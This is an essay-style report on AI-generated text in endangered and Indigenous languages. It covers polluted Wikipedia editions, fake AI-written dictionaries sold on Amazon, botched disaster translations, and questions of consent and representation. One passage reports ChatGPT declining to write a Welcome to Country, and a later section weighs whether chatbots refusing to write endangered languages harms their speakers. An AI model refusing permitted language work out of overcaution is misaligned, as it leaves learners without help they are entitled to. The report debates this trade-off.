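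Filtering only partly solves the problem. Suppose a corpus has 20,000 machine-made sentences and 10,000 human ones, and a detector catches 90% of the machine-made sentences but wrongly discards 10% of the human ones. The developer is left with 2,000 machine-made sentences and 9,000 human ones, so 18% of the corpus is still machine-made. Losing 1,000 human sentences would not matter in English, but here they are a tenth of the available human writing.

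The loop does damage only if the new text is worse than the existing text. The best models now write Irish and Scottish Gaelic fairly well, and their output might be better than some of the older text online. But older machine-made text, such as translations from 2021, stays online after the models improve, and crawlers copy it as readily as newer text.

### Wikipedia editions with hardly any speakers

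On 12 September 2025, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee, which decides whether language editions open and close, announced that the Greenlandic Wikipedia would close. The decision is in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), a page on Meta-Wiki, where Wikimedia volunteers organise their work.

Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to the edition in twenty years. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-made articles were often nonsense. They had come first from experimental Greenlandic translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, which added the language in June 2024. The edition's one active administrator, who has academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete these articles. The committee cited the risk of harm to the language and a "seemingly negative attitude"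 to the project in Greenland.

The closure stops new articles, but the committee decided to move the remaining ones to the Incubator, Wikimedia's public site for trial editions. Any developer who had already copied the articles still has them. The decision includes no figure for how much of the text was machine-made.

In the article *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Judah, 2025), MIT Technology Review estimated that more than two thirds of the Inuktitut Wikipedia's pages longer than several sentences contained machine-made passages. Inuktitut is a language of northern Canada, related to Greenlandic. Volunteers working on four African languages told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their Wikipedia editions were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are rough, because the volunteers were estimating and the Inuktitut figure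 counts a page with one machine-made paragraph the same as a page that is entirely machine-made.

Small Wikipedia editions also contained bad text before today's models existed. Tatariya and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that non-native speakers seemed to have written the Wikipedias in Yorùbá and Twi, two West African languages, and had left out accents that speakers need. Another team, working on creole languages, found sentences that speakers could not understand. AI has mostly made it faster for people to write in languages they do not know.

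It is harder to show that the bad articles end up in later models, because most developers do not publish their training data, but there is some indirect evidence. When Tatariya and colleagues tried to train DeepSeek, a language model from China, further on small Wikipedias, it predicted the text well almost immediately, which suggests that its developers had already used Wikipedia. Only Google could say whether its translator learned from the articles that its own users had put on the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

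### An audit of Wikipedia's text

In a paper published at a leading computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Tatariya and colleagues tried to measure how much of Wikipedia is poor quality. Wikipedia has more than 340 active language editions and about 65 million articles, far too many for speakers to read. So they ran every edition except English through software that developers normally use to clean up messy web pages. They reasoned that the software would remove very little from a good edition.

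The software first deleted characters from the wrong writing system, such as English text in the Cherokee edition. It then removed articles whose text was identical to another article's. Finally, it removed near-duplicates, defined as articles that scored above 0.85 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap.

| Step | Articles removed | Text removed, by characters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong writing system | 0.01% | 3.33% |
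| Identical articles | 1% | 0.16% |
| Near-duplicates | 28.33% | 8.18% |
| Total | 29.36% | 11.68% |

The software removed almost 60% of the articles in the Yorùbá Wikipedia as identical copies, many of which contained only the word *Ìtokasí*, "reference". In Dagbani, a language of Ghana, 48 places had the same one-line article. Bots, programs that insert names and numbers from a database into a fixed sentence, wrote most of the near-duplicates. They wrote about 99% of the articles in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and the software removed 80% of that edition's 6.1 million articles.

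The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming was mostly a copy of the English one. The researchers blame machine translation tools, which can leave whole sections untranslated.

They then tested whether deleting the text made models perform worse. They trained small models from scratch in 50 languages, once on the full edition and once on the cleaned one, and had each model sort texts by topic. Most scores changed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the Cebuano model improved by 12%. Deleting the same number of articles at random hurt performance noticeably more, so the software had evidently removed the less useful ones.

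For Acehnese, a language of Indonesia, the result was the opposite. Its edition had only 13,000 articles, and the score fell by 0.12 after the software removed 54% of them. But when the researchers fine-tuned XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, the cleaned text gave a score 0.08 higher than the original text did. A developer with very little text may therefore need to keep even poor articles when training from scratch, but can be more selective when fine-tuning.

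For most of the lower-quality editions, XLM-R also performed better when fine-tuned on the cleaned text. On a reading comprehension test, all but one of the fine-tuned models improved. Cleaning made little difference in a larger experiment that trained one model on the 100 biggest editions together.

The audit is good evidence that text produced in bulk by programs can be useless or harmful for training, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots' text, because the software looked only for foreign characters and repetition. A bad translation that uses the right alphabet and doesn't repeat wording from elsewhere would pass all three steps. The software could not even detect English passages in editions that use the Latin alphabet, such as the Greenlandic one. The true share of bad text could therefore be much higher than 12% in some editions, and only readers of those languages could find out.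 The experiments also used models that classify text rather than write it.

Small editions can be good. The researchers sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text survived, and the top tier included 113 languages with very little data. They think dedicated volunteers look after these editions.

### Language books on Amazon

Learners who buy a book can't check who wrote it as easily as they can see who edited a Wikipedia article. Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic coordinates work on Anishinaabemowin, also called Ojibwe, for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, and collects books about the language. Becking reports in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern* that McLeod-Shabogesic ordered *The Most Frequently Used Ojibwe Verbs* from Amazon and found it "riddled with inaccurate translations". The supposed author was Noah Whitecloud. She found similar books for Plains Cree, Inuktitut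 and Yurok, with the author's name and home community changed to suit each language.

For APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*, a reporter showed Kevin Lewis, who teaches Plains Cree, a book of adjectives in the language by "Thomas Bear". Lewis saw within seconds that something was wrong. The book translated *nikan*, "in the front", as "all", and contained words he had never seen. Cree also has no real adjectives, since it expresses most such ideas with verbs. Lewis had never heard of Bear, though people who teach Plains Cree generally know one another. The books in the series cost between 45 and 65 Canadian dollars.

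Arppe (2024), a linguist at the University of Alberta, went through sample entries one by one in *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence* and judged five of the first eight verbs and three of the first seven nouns entirely wrong.

| Cree word in the book | Meaning in the book | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *amisk* | time | beaver |
| *êkwa* | thing | and |
| *niteh* | want | my heart |
| *itêw* | be | he or she speaks to someone |
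| *mîcisow* | get | he or she has a meal |

The example sentences were no better. The one for "I get two medicines" reads at best as an ungrammatical attempt at "I eat two medicines".

Arppe first feared that somebody had scraped the university's Cree dictionary. Arppe then asked the free version of ChatGPT for ten common Cree verbs with example sentences, and got very similar material. The word *nīhithaw* appeared as "to sleep" in the list of verbs, "you" in the index to that list, and "happy" in a later list of adjectives. Arppe concluded that a publisher could produce a book this way for almost any language. Similar books were on sale for Sanskrit and for Norn, which has had no native speakers for well over a century.

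This is fairly strong evidence, but not proof, that a chatbot wrote the books. APTN also ran the Cree book's introduction through three AI detectors, which all rated it 100% machine-made, but such tools can be wrong. Nobody has publicly identified the seller. Whether a person or a chatbot wrote the books makes little difference to buyers, since a book that calls a beaver "time" is worthless to them either way.

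Amazon removed the Cree adjectives book and several others after APTN contacted the company. A spokesperson said Amazon has guidelines on what people may sell, "whether AI-generated or not", and removes books that break them. Its rules require authors to disclose machine-made text, but this offers little protection against a publisher who invents the author. A handful of similar books stayed on sale. The Ojibwe series became unavailable after an outcry on social media and then returned under new listings.

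In December 2024 the Montreal Gazette found more of these books, this time for Abenaki, a language of Quebec and New England. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Can A.I. Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages?*, they contained wrong translations and words that were not Abenaki. CBC News' *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026) reports that such dictionaries were still circulating in March 2026. Removing books one complaint at a time has evidently not stopped them, and the same few teachers and linguists have to find them each time.

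### What happens to the learners

McLeod-Shabogesic worries about beginners who study such a book, try out what they learned and then feel hurt and discouraged. Others have to unlearn what they picked up. Jared Coleman, a computer scientist whose tribal language is Owens Valley Paiute, told Smithsonian magazine that people easily "start saying things wrong" once misinformation about a language spreads.

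These fears are reasonable, and they come from people who know the learners. But the reports about the books do not measure the harm. They include no sales figures and no data on how many false words buyers remembered, or for how long. A student who takes the book to a weekly class might unlearn the mistakes in a fortnight, while someone in a distant city with no teacher might keep them for years and teach them to a child. Lewis thinks the books show how badly people in cities and towns need proper classes. More classes would also help learners unlearn the mistakes sooner.

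Researchers could find out more by testing people who have already used one of the books, sending them to a good class, and testing them again a few months later. They should probably not run the more obvious experiment of deliberately teaching false words to learners of an endangered language.

### The Alaska disaster forms

One well-known case of gibberish in an Indigenous language probably did not involve AI. After Typhoon Merbok damaged homes and fishing camps along Alaska's west coast in September 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) hired a Californian company, Accent on Languages, to translate aid application instructions into Iñupiaq and Yugtun, the region's main Yup'ik language. Julia Jimmie, who grew up speaking Yugtun and is a translator at KYUK, the public radio station that broke the story, could not understand the forms (KYUK 2023).

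Reporting from the time points to copying, though some people have since suspected AI translation. Gary Holton, a linguist who has worked on Alaska's languages for decades, recognised phrases from a book of texts that a researcher had collected in the Russian Far East in the 1940s. He said in High Country News' *How Alaska Natives are underserved by emergency translation services* that "it didn't take 30 seconds" to see that entire forms "were copied verbatim". Fortune (2023) reports that the archivist of the Alaska Native Language Center identified the book as a 2011 edition. The Iñupiaq forms used the script of Inuktitut, a language written in Canada, and Inuktitut speakers could not make sense of them either.

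The copying does not quite rule out a model, because models can reproduce passages from their training data. But the company did the work in autumn 2022, around when ChatGPT first appeared, and none of this reporting offers evidence that the company used a model. The simpler explanation is that somebody found a text labelled "Yupik" and pasted in pieces of it. The company agreed to refund FEMA, according to KTOO's *Company to refund FEMA for botched Yup'ik and Iñupiaq translations*. Federal officials later opened a civil rights investigation.

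The case is therefore poor evidence about AI, but it does show how bad text gets published. FEMA paid a company with no record of working in Alaska's languages, could not read the work itself, and apparently had no speaker check the forms before they went out, so it would have missed bad text from a chatbot just as easily.

AI did come up after another storm, Halong, in 2025, when reporters asked about Prisma, a contractor that combines AI with human translators. FEMA did not directly answer whether it was working with the company, KYUK (2025) reported, and High Country News' *Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster?* found it unclear whether Prisma had contacted tribal leaders in the region. Human translators might well prevent another set of unreadable forms, but using them would not mean the tribes had agreed to let Prisma use their languages.

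### What changes when speakers check the text

The Welsh Wikipedia had 29 active editors at the start of 2026, against nearly 39,000 for English. The National Library of Wales, with money from the Welsh Government, wanted to add 1,000 biographies of people in film, television and music. *Developing responsible approaches to AI generated content in the Welsh language* (Evans, 2026) describes how the library did it.

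Evans used Wikidata, Wikimedia's open database, to fill in names, dates, places and lists of films in standard Welsh sentences. ChatGPT wrote only a summary of 100 to 150 words, based on the English article about the same person. Its Welsh was sometimes poor when it summarised directly into the language, but much better when it summarised in English first and then translated.

Almost all the 1,000 texts still needed small corrections. ChatGPT often translated "silent films" as "quiet films", and some sentences were correct but clumsy. Evans could fix repeated mistakes in all the articles at once. Very few of the facts were wrong, and those mistakes seemed to come from misreading the English. The library then published a sample for the Welsh editors to review. They found inconsistent terms and more grammatical errors, and the main batch went online only after the errors were fixed and the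 editors agreed.

Evans says that all this took a fraction of the time needed to write the articles from scratch. That is believable, although Evans ran the project and gives no hours or error counts. The editors found mistakes in a sample of text that somebody had already proofread, so the articles they did not see probably contain some similar mistakes.

In the earlier arithmetic, checking would change what the next model learns, even though two thirds of the corpus would still be machine-made. If a speaker replaced the copied possession pattern wherever it appeared, the idiomatic one would go from 23% of cases to 90%. The figure to worry about is therefore the share of unchecked text. Evans hopes for this effect, since developers train models on the Welsh Wikipedia and better articles should improve the models' Welsh. However, checking the grammar does not change what an article covers.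 These biographies summarise English articles, so Welsh readers get what English editors thought worth including.

Checking also takes time that speakers of a smaller language may not have. If each article took 15 minutes, 1,000 articles would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. A national library can pay for that, but Haida's few fluent speakers would have 250 fewer hours to spend with learners. Such a community might do better to publish 50 articles that its speakers care about.

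Speakers of Nawat, a critically endangered language of El Salvador, built their Wikipedia themselves. The language had 1,135 native speakers in the 2024 census. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* reports that the edition became official in January 2026, after 16 years in the Incubator, where it was inactive for much of that time. A collective called Timumachtikan Nawat ("We Learn Nawat") revived it. Elders, other native speakers, people of Nawat descent and new learners held workshops where they coined words for modern things and translated the site's menus. The edition now has more than 1,000 articles. One is about Nantzin Sixta Pérez García, who wrote the first Nawat dictionary but is little known outside the area.

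The Nawat edition of Wikipedia had a group of people who wanted it and met regularly to work on it, which Wikimedia looks for before it makes an edition official. The number of speakers cannot explain why the Nawat edition opened and the Greenlandic one closed, since Greenlandic has about fifty times as many speakers.

It is too early to call the Nawat edition a success. Speakers have traditionally passed on what they know by word of mouth, so editors have few written sources to cite. Some contributors are still learning Nawat, including a student in Morocco who took the collective's online classes. They will make mistakes, which crawlers will copy too, but they can ask the elders in the group to correct their writing.

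## When a model is taken to speak for a community

Anyone who doubts an article on the Nawat Wikipedia can ask who wrote it and whether an elder corrected it. A chatbot's answer in Nawat has no named author or reviewer. Readers who don't know the language may assume the answer is what Nawat speakers think, and better grammar would make them more likely to assume so.

### Depicting a people and standing for them

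Representing a community can mean depicting it, as a painting does, or speaking for it, as a delegate does. A model depicts a community whenever it writes about it, and the usual complaint about a depiction is that it is inaccurate. Speaking for a community requires its permission, so a model that is taken to do so without permission can be a problem even if every sentence it writes is true.

Suppose a mining company asks a chatbot what a nation thinks of a planned road, and the chatbot correctly answers that most members oppose it. The chatbot has only described the nation's views. If the company then files the answer as the nation's reply to an official consultation, it treats the chatbot as a delegate, and the nation loses its chance to bargain over the route.

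People, like chatbots, can be taken to speak for a community. Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, distinguish speaking as a member of a group, which expresses a member's perspective, from speaking for the group, which makes the words the group's own. For example, when a drug company's spokesperson announces trial results, the company has made the claim and must answer for it. Townsend and Lupin think speaking for a group requires authority from the group, an intention to speak for it, and an audience that recognises both.

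A chatbot usually has no authority from the group, and it is doubtful that a program can intend to represent anybody. But readers can still take its answer as the group's. In Townsend and Lupin's view, the group has not spoken when this happens, although its audience thinks it has. They describe a case in Uganda, where organisations consulting villagers about a forest programme invited bricklayers, charcoal dealers and timber traders as "representatives", though nobody had chosen them. In Nigeria, the organisers of a similar programme picked villagers they considered typical. A language model, which learns to produce typical text, would be an even more convenient choice because it is available at any hour and costs almost nothing.

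On the Stanford philosopher Wendy Salkin's account, as Townsend and Lupin describe it, someone becomes a group's informal representative when an audience treats them as one, even if neither that person nor the group agreed. Townsend and Lupin object that a government could then get a people's consent by listening only to members who were ready to give it. They are right about what should bind a group, but Salkin's account better explains how an unauthorised speaker gains influence. In *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, a Stanford interview about Salkin's 2024 book, Salkin points out that "one cannot, after all, impeach the unelected," so the people represented have little recourse.

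### Why readers make the mistake

Most outsiders cannot judge a text in an endangered language, so they have to rely on other signs, such as a confident tone or a tidy layout. The language itself is another sign, because hardly anyone outside the community can write it. A fluent page therefore looks like a member's work.

Readers of a small language could once reasonably assume that a member of its community wrote any given page. Suppose people publish 1,000 pages a year in the language, and community members write 950 of them. The assumption is then right 95% of the time. If models add 4,000 pages, it is right only 19% of the time (950 out of 5,000), but readers who can't tell the pages apart have no reason to drop it. Readers don't assume this about English, because so many kinds of people write it.

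A chatbot also gives a single answer when communities disagree. If three nations disagree about a proposal, a journalist who telephones all three will hear the disagreement, but one who asks a chatbot what "the community" thinks will get a few smooth paragraphs, perhaps with a sentence near the end noting that views differ.

It can be very hard to correct an audience that takes one speaker to represent a whole community. Townsend and Lupin retell the experience of "Jay", an Aboriginal civil servant in Australia whom the researcher Elizabeth Ganter interviewed. Jay told colleagues that his views were not those of Aboriginal Australia and that they should ask Aboriginal people themselves, but they continued to treat whatever he said as an Indigenous perspective. Eventually he responded to such questions with a "blank face". Another civil servant, "Bob", suspected that his department wanted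 Aboriginal staff so that it could sound as if it had consulted Aboriginal people. A department could use a chatbot for the same purpose, and a chatbot would be less likely than an employee to object.

### Alcoff's argument, and how far it fits a machine

The philosopher Linda Alcoff opens *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991) with the case of Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author who wrote semi-fictional accounts of Native women's lives in the first person, as if she were Native. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers asked Cameron to step aside because her writing was disempowering Native authors, and she agreed.

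Alcoff traced the unease about such cases to two beliefs. One is that a speaker's social position affects the meaning and truth of what they say, and that nobody can simply set that position aside. The other is that speaking from some privileged positions is dangerous, because privileged people who speak for less privileged people have often reinforced the oppression of those they speak for. Alcoff also argued that describing people and speaking for them are hard to separate, since anyone who describes a group's situation may also be speaking in its place.

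Speaking only for oneself has drawbacks too. Alcoff asked whether it is "ever valid to speak for others who are unlike me", and argued that a privileged person who keeps quiet may be neglecting a duty to speak against oppression. Alcoff recalled a well-known theorist who came to lecture on the politics of postmodernism, announced that as a white man he could not speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives, and disappointed the audience by talking about architecture instead. A rule that people may speak only for their own groups doesn't settle much either. Alcoff, who is half white American and half Panamanian mestiza, belonged to several groups and did not fit neatly into any of them.

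A language model has no family, home or social position, but its answers can reflect the positions of the people who wrote its training text. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, cite an earlier finding that the answers of Anthropic's Claude to controversial questions were 11.7% closer to American views than to Chinese ones. They also asked ChatGPT about Captain James Cook's relationship with Hawaiʻi. It described an initial welcome, growing tensions and Cook's death in 1779, but left out Cook's attempt to kidnap the ruling chief Kalaniʻōpuʻu and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. Readers may find the point of view in this answer harder to spot than Cameron's.

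Alcoff's worry about privilege applies more directly, because it concerns effects. The complaint against Cameron was about what her writing did to Native authors, and nobody questioned her intentions. A publisher with a chatbot could produce more first-person "Native" stories in an afternoon than Cameron wrote in years, and those stories would compete with Native authors' work whether or not the model intended anything.

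More capable models might weaken one common argument for preferring representatives who belong to the group, which is that members are likely to know more about it. A model that had read every published source on a people might answer more questions about their history correctly than some members could. But a page from Stanford lists three other arguments that Salkin has identified, which concern credibility, self-determination and crowding out. A people's right to choose who speaks for them doesn't depend on how much the speaker knows, and a knowledgeable model could crowd members out even more effectively than an ignorant one.

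The argument fits chatbots least well on answerability. Cameron could listen to the Native writers, understand their complaint and stop. A chatbot can produce an apology for one user and then repeat the same text for the next, unless its developer changes something. The community therefore has to complain to the people who chose to publish the text and can take it down, such as those at the company that offers the model or the school that puts its output on a website.

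Alcoff did not think permission settles every question about speaking for a group, because an authorised representative still has to interpret what the group wants, unless they are reading out a text that someone else supplied. Similarly, a nation that approves a chatbot has not approved the sentences it will write next year, but a program that plays a message written by the nation's council only relays the council's words.

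### Elders' teachings that no elder gave

In March 2026 CBC News reported that AI-generated dictionaries, histories and elders' teachings were circulating online. The experts it consulted warned that this material could be harming cultures and language revitalization. They included several Indigenous technologists, according to the Endangered Languages Project's *CBC Article*. CBC also quoted a warning that users can find it hard to judge "how responsible or accurate or authentic the information is".

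Dictionaries, histories and teachings need different checks. A teacher can find the wrong entries in a generated dictionary by comparing it with a reliable one, as teachers have done with the fake language books on Amazon. A historian can test some of a generated history against letters, court records and oral accounts. But a teaching gets much of its authority from the elder who gave it and the people that elder learned from. A generated proverb about patience may be harmless, or even wise, with nothing in its wording to correct, but the claim that an elder said it is false.

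This could also harm real elders. A young person who has read twenty invented teachings on a stranger's website may doubt an elder whose real teaching contradicts them. How often this happens is unknown, and the experts described the harm only as possible. The Eastern Door, a newspaper in the Mohawk community of Kahnawà:ke, was less cautious, writing that AI "is confusing, homogenizing, and degrading Indigenous cultures" and that communities desperately need translators however far the technology advances.

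### Voices of the living and the dead

A synthetic voice can seem to come from a particular person as well as from a community. In their 2026 guidance note, Pine and two Indigenous-language organisations report that communities fear AI will be used to produce offensive or culturally inappropriate material in their languages and to impersonate members without their consent, especially members who have died.

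Developers can have very different degrees of consent for the voices they use. According to the guidance note, Meta had none from the Indigenous speakers in Canada whose Bible readings it used, while the Haida team had permission from the family of Áljuhl, the dead speaker in its recordings. The Haida team clearly did better, but Áljuhl herself could not consent.

Permission from Áljuhl's family allows the team to use the recordings, but it can't make a new sentence her own, because she never meant to say it. This hardly matters when a learner hears the voice pronounce the word for seaweed, but it would matter a great deal if the voice gave an opinion on a land claim or on how the Haida should raise their children. Permission to build a voice should therefore specify what the voice may be made to say, and a family that is comfortable with vocabulary lessons should be able to rule out speeches.

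Disguising the voice, as the Haida team tried to do, protects the individual speaker but leaves open whether listeners will take the model to speak for the community. Haida has so few fluent speakers that listeners may well assume an unfamiliar fluent voice belongs to one of them.

Using an invented person to represent a community raises the question of the community's consent, even when no individual's consent is missing. Suppose a museum commissions an animated "elder" with a made-up face and a voice blended from many recordings, and has a chatbot write the script. No single person can complain that the museum copied them, and if each speaker signed a broad release, the museum may have every individual permission it needs. Visitors will still leave thinking they have heard from the community whose clothes the figure wears. The museum should ask the community's own institutions for permission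 before it opens the exhibit, and offer them the chance to put a real elder on the screen instead.

### What teachers in Hawaiʻi asked for

Hawaiʻi's public schools must teach Hawaiian culture and language, and many of their teachers now prepare lessons with AI. In March 2025, Zhao and colleagues held four one-hour workshops with 22 teachers at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu, one of which has a Hawaiian immersion programme. All but one of the teachers had used AI, 15 had used it in their teaching, and about 40% had used it for tasks involving Hawaiian culture. Half had encountered AI output that conflicted with the history or perspectives they had learned or wanted to teach.

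After discussing their own experiences, the teachers looked at output from ChatGPT and Gemini. It included a maths puzzle for ten-year-olds in Honolulu, a conversation between a pupil and a simulated Captain Cook, and pictures of a "modern classroom in Hawaiʻi" and an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for printing cloth. Teachers in two workshops sketched as many ideas as they could for tools that would reveal problems in such output. Teachers in the other two developed some of these ideas into storyboards. Three researchers then sorted the transcripts, notes and sketches into themes and identified five kinds of cultural misrepresentation.

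| Concern | Example |
|---|---|
| Mistakes | ChatGPT confused two traditional stories about Maui |
| Shallow references | The maths puzzle was about picking pineapples, a crop with a large part in the islands' colonisation |
| Western viewpoint | History followed the US government's account and left out Queen Liliʻuokalani's |
| Too little diversity | Every child in the classroom pictures looked Polynesian |
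| A culture stuck in the past | The "modern" classroom looked like one from the 1980s |

Content can misrepresent a community without containing a factual error. For example, a puzzle about pineapples can have a correct answer and still present the islands as tourists or plantation owners saw them.

The teachers asked for three kinds of tool. One would show whose perspectives an answer included and whose were missing. Another would flag problems and let pupils report bias, as practice in critical reading. The third would trace a source's genealogy, showing who wrote it and who taught the writer. An ordinary citation would not be enough, because two practitioners can interpret the same proverb differently without either being wrong. As one teacher explained, "You're always going back to who was their teacher?" A chatbot's answer has no such lineage, though some of the texts it draws on do.

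The teachers did not always agree. Most found the pineapple puzzle offensive, but some in one workshop saw no bias in it. Teachers in the same workshop had never heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, so they could not have noticed that its picture was wrong. One workshop wanted state education officials to oversee the tools, another wanted no government or political involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide. Some immersion teachers were also afraid to share their materials online in case hostile people misused them, which would make a public database of trusted sources hard to build.

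The study is good evidence of what these teachers wanted, but it can't show whether the tools would work, because the researchers produced designs and did not test a finished tool. The teachers were volunteers who all taught young children on one island. Each workshop opened with a short presentation on AI and its biases, which may have influenced what the teachers mentioned. No one took part as a pupil or cultural practitioner. Two of the nine researchers are Native Hawaiian, but the three who analysed the workshops were cultural outsiders. The team originally planned a general auditing tool for Hawaiʻi's teachers, but dropped it after hearing how much cultural knowledge depends on local relationships and trust.

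### Asking a model to answer as a member

Some researchers now use language models in place of people in surveys and experiments. They give the model an identity, such as "a 40-year-old woman from this nation", and ask it to answer as that person. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) warns that the answers can misportray identity groups and flatten the differences within them.

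Flattening and misportrayal can occur separately. Suppose 60 of 100 members of a nation favour a language chatbot and 40 oppose it. A researcher asks a model to answer the same question 100 times as a member of that nation, and 95 of its answers are in favour. The answers match the majority view but almost entirely omit the minority view, which is flattening. If 95 answers are against, the model also misportrays the nation. Flattening is likely in a program that favours probable text. Misportrayal is likely when outsiders have written most of the text that mentions a group by name, as they have for many small peoples.

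*Unequal Voices* (2025) looked for a similar problem in fiction. It used a measure called "topic divergence" to compare model-written stories about queer characters with those about characters from dominant groups. In some cases, the stories about queer characters kept to a narrow range of subjects, often their identity and marginalisation, while the stories about other characters covered a wide range. Some difference is realistic, since people in a marginalised group do have certain experiences more often. But a writer who relied on such a model might never produce a queer character whose main problem is unrelated to being queer.

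*Unequal Voices* did not test Indigenous characters, so it is only indirect evidence here. An anecdote from the Hawaiʻi workshops is consistent with its findings. One teacher said that every image an AI tool made about Hawaiʻi contained people in hula skirts, even when the request did not mention them.

A proper test would ask a varied group of community members questions they considered fair, then compare their answers with a model's imitation of them. It should count how many of the members' distinct views the model reproduces, as well as check whether its average answer is right. Members would also need a say in whether to run the test, because people who want to avoid consulting the community would be more likely to use a model that passed. The issue could soon reach classrooms, since some school AI platforms already let pupils chat with simulated historical figures. Misrepresenting Queen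 Liliʻuokalani in this way would be even worse than misrepresenting Captain Cook, because pupils seldom hear her own account.

### What could change at the point of output

The easiest remedy is a label stating that a machine wrote the text and that nobody in the community approved it. Jay repeatedly told people in person that he did not speak for Aboriginal Australia, and they ignored him, which is a reason not to expect too much of labels. Salkin also observes that audiences often persist after a person disavows the role of spokesperson, and thinks the duty to change falls mainly on the audience. Labels also get lost when people copy text. They are still worth having, because labelling is honest and would help later developers filter machine-made text out of a corpus. One Hawaiʻi teacher wanted "a very blatant warning signal" for pupils, which might work better than small print under a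 chat window.

Naming the source and dialect would give readers something to check. A model usually can't do this reliably for a sentence it composes from its weights, which blend many texts. It is easier if software first retrieves passages from a chosen collection, because it can then display each passage with its speaker and dialect. Zhao and colleagues think that existing methods can retrieve related sources, but that reliably tracing an answer to its origins is still difficult. But if a chatbot paraphrases an elder badly and puts her name underneath, readers will trust the paraphrase because of her. It would be safer to show her own words and keep the chatbot's explanation visibly separate.

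A chatbot could also refer users to a language authority, a person or body the community recognises as entitled to decide or certify matters of its language. This depends on knowing who that is. Pine and the two organisations want communities to ask companies how they verify that the speakers they work with have a mandate to share or check the community's information. The authority also needs time to answer. An office with two staff could not help every learner with a verb, so a chatbot should reserve referrals for questions where a wrong answer would do real damage, such as the wording of a memorial.

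Some chatbots already decline a few ceremonial requests. In Australia, a Welcome to Country is a formal welcome that only an elder can deliver, while an Acknowledgement of Country is a shorter statement of respect that other people can make. Alterator, Maddox and colleagues (2025) report in *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education* that ChatGPT, when asked for a Welcome, might explain that only an elder can give one and offer a template for an Acknowledgement instead. They object that an Acknowledgement should be personal and meaningful, which a template is not.

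ChatGPT's caution about the Welcome probably depends on how widely Australians have written about the rule. A small community's rules about a funeral song may not appear online, and publishing a list of forbidden songs could reveal something private. The community might do better to give developers broad categories, such as prayers, mourning songs and anything in the name of an ancestor. Even then, a person running a downloaded model could ignore the restriction.

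The strictest remedy is to generate text only with the community's approval. For speech, under the guidance note, community collaborators should decide how people use and distribute synthesised audio. Approving each text gives the community the most control, but it is slow. If a chatbot gave learners 500 answers a day and a reviewer needed ten minutes for each, the reviewing would take about 83 hours a day. Ten minutes is reasonable for a road sign, a museum panel or a government notice, so anything an organisation publishes in a community's name should get individual approval. For private practice in ordering coffee or describing the weather, the community could approve the chatbot as a whole, test it from time to time and withdraw approval if it got worse.

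### Does refusing to speak a language erase it?

If a company responded to these worries by stopping its chatbot from writing in endangered languages, it would widen the gap between those languages' life among their speakers and their weak presence in digital systems. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) treats this gap as an injustice. Such systems can fail to recognise what people contribute in their own languages, and can leave them without shared ways to describe their experience. A teenager who writes to a chatbot in her grandmother's language and gets English back may conclude that the language is no use on a phone. A company that did not want to pay for the work could also use "respect" as a convenient excuse.

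The best reply is that a chatbot can understand a language without writing it. *Data Caricatures* (2025), which examines African American Language in training data, says systems that fail to understand the variety put its speakers at a disadvantage, but it also cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that wrote mainstream white English. A chatbot could take the teenager's question in her grandmother's language, answer in English and direct her to recordings of real speakers.

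The parallel with African American Language is imperfect because its millions of speakers can easily find people to talk to. A learner of an endangered language may want a chatbot because she has nobody else to practise with, and an answer in English would not help her do that. A model also has to train on a language to understand it well, so the question of consent to training remains.

A company that blocks a language without asking anyone has also made a decision for the community. While it waits for an answer, it could let its chatbot read the language and direct learners to courses and recordings, but not write in it. Learners would be unable to practice with the chatbot in the meantime, so the company should ask promptly and not use the wait as an excuse to put off a decision. If the community then wants a practice partner, the company can let the chatbot write in the language within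 a day, whereas it can't recall teachings the chatbot invented once people have copied them.

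## Who gains from the data and the tools

A community may want a practice chatbot but object to the terms. Its elders supply the speech, a university or company builds the program, and the community's school may end up paying to use it. The sums are often small, but people still fight over them because whoever holds the recordings usually decides who else can use them.

### From a kitchen table to a subscription

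An elder might record stories for a visiting linguist, who puts the tapes in an archive. Researchers then turn them into a dataset, one company trains a model on it, and another sells lessons that use the model. This pattern is common, though terms vary between projects.

| Step | Who gets money | Who gets credit | Who can say no later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The elder, if anyone offers a fee | The elder, if the label names her | The elder, only if she kept that right |
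| Collector | The linguist, through a salary or grant | The linguist, as author | The linguist, as copyright holder |
| Archive | The archive, through public or university funds | The archive, as holder | The archive, to new users |
| Dataset | The researchers, through grants or wages | The researchers, in citations | The researchers, until others have copies |
| Model | The developer, through sales or investment | The developer | The developer, until it publishes the weights |
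| Paid service | The seller, from subscribers | The seller | The seller, at any time |

The elder usually gets a single fee and earns nothing from later sales unless her contract gives her a share. She may also be unable to change her mind. Taiuru illustrates this with a Māori story in which Māui traps Hine-Roriki's voice in a calabash, uses it to call the wind and refuses to return it. In Taiuru's view, people who have been recorded can likewise never get their voices back or control who uses them.

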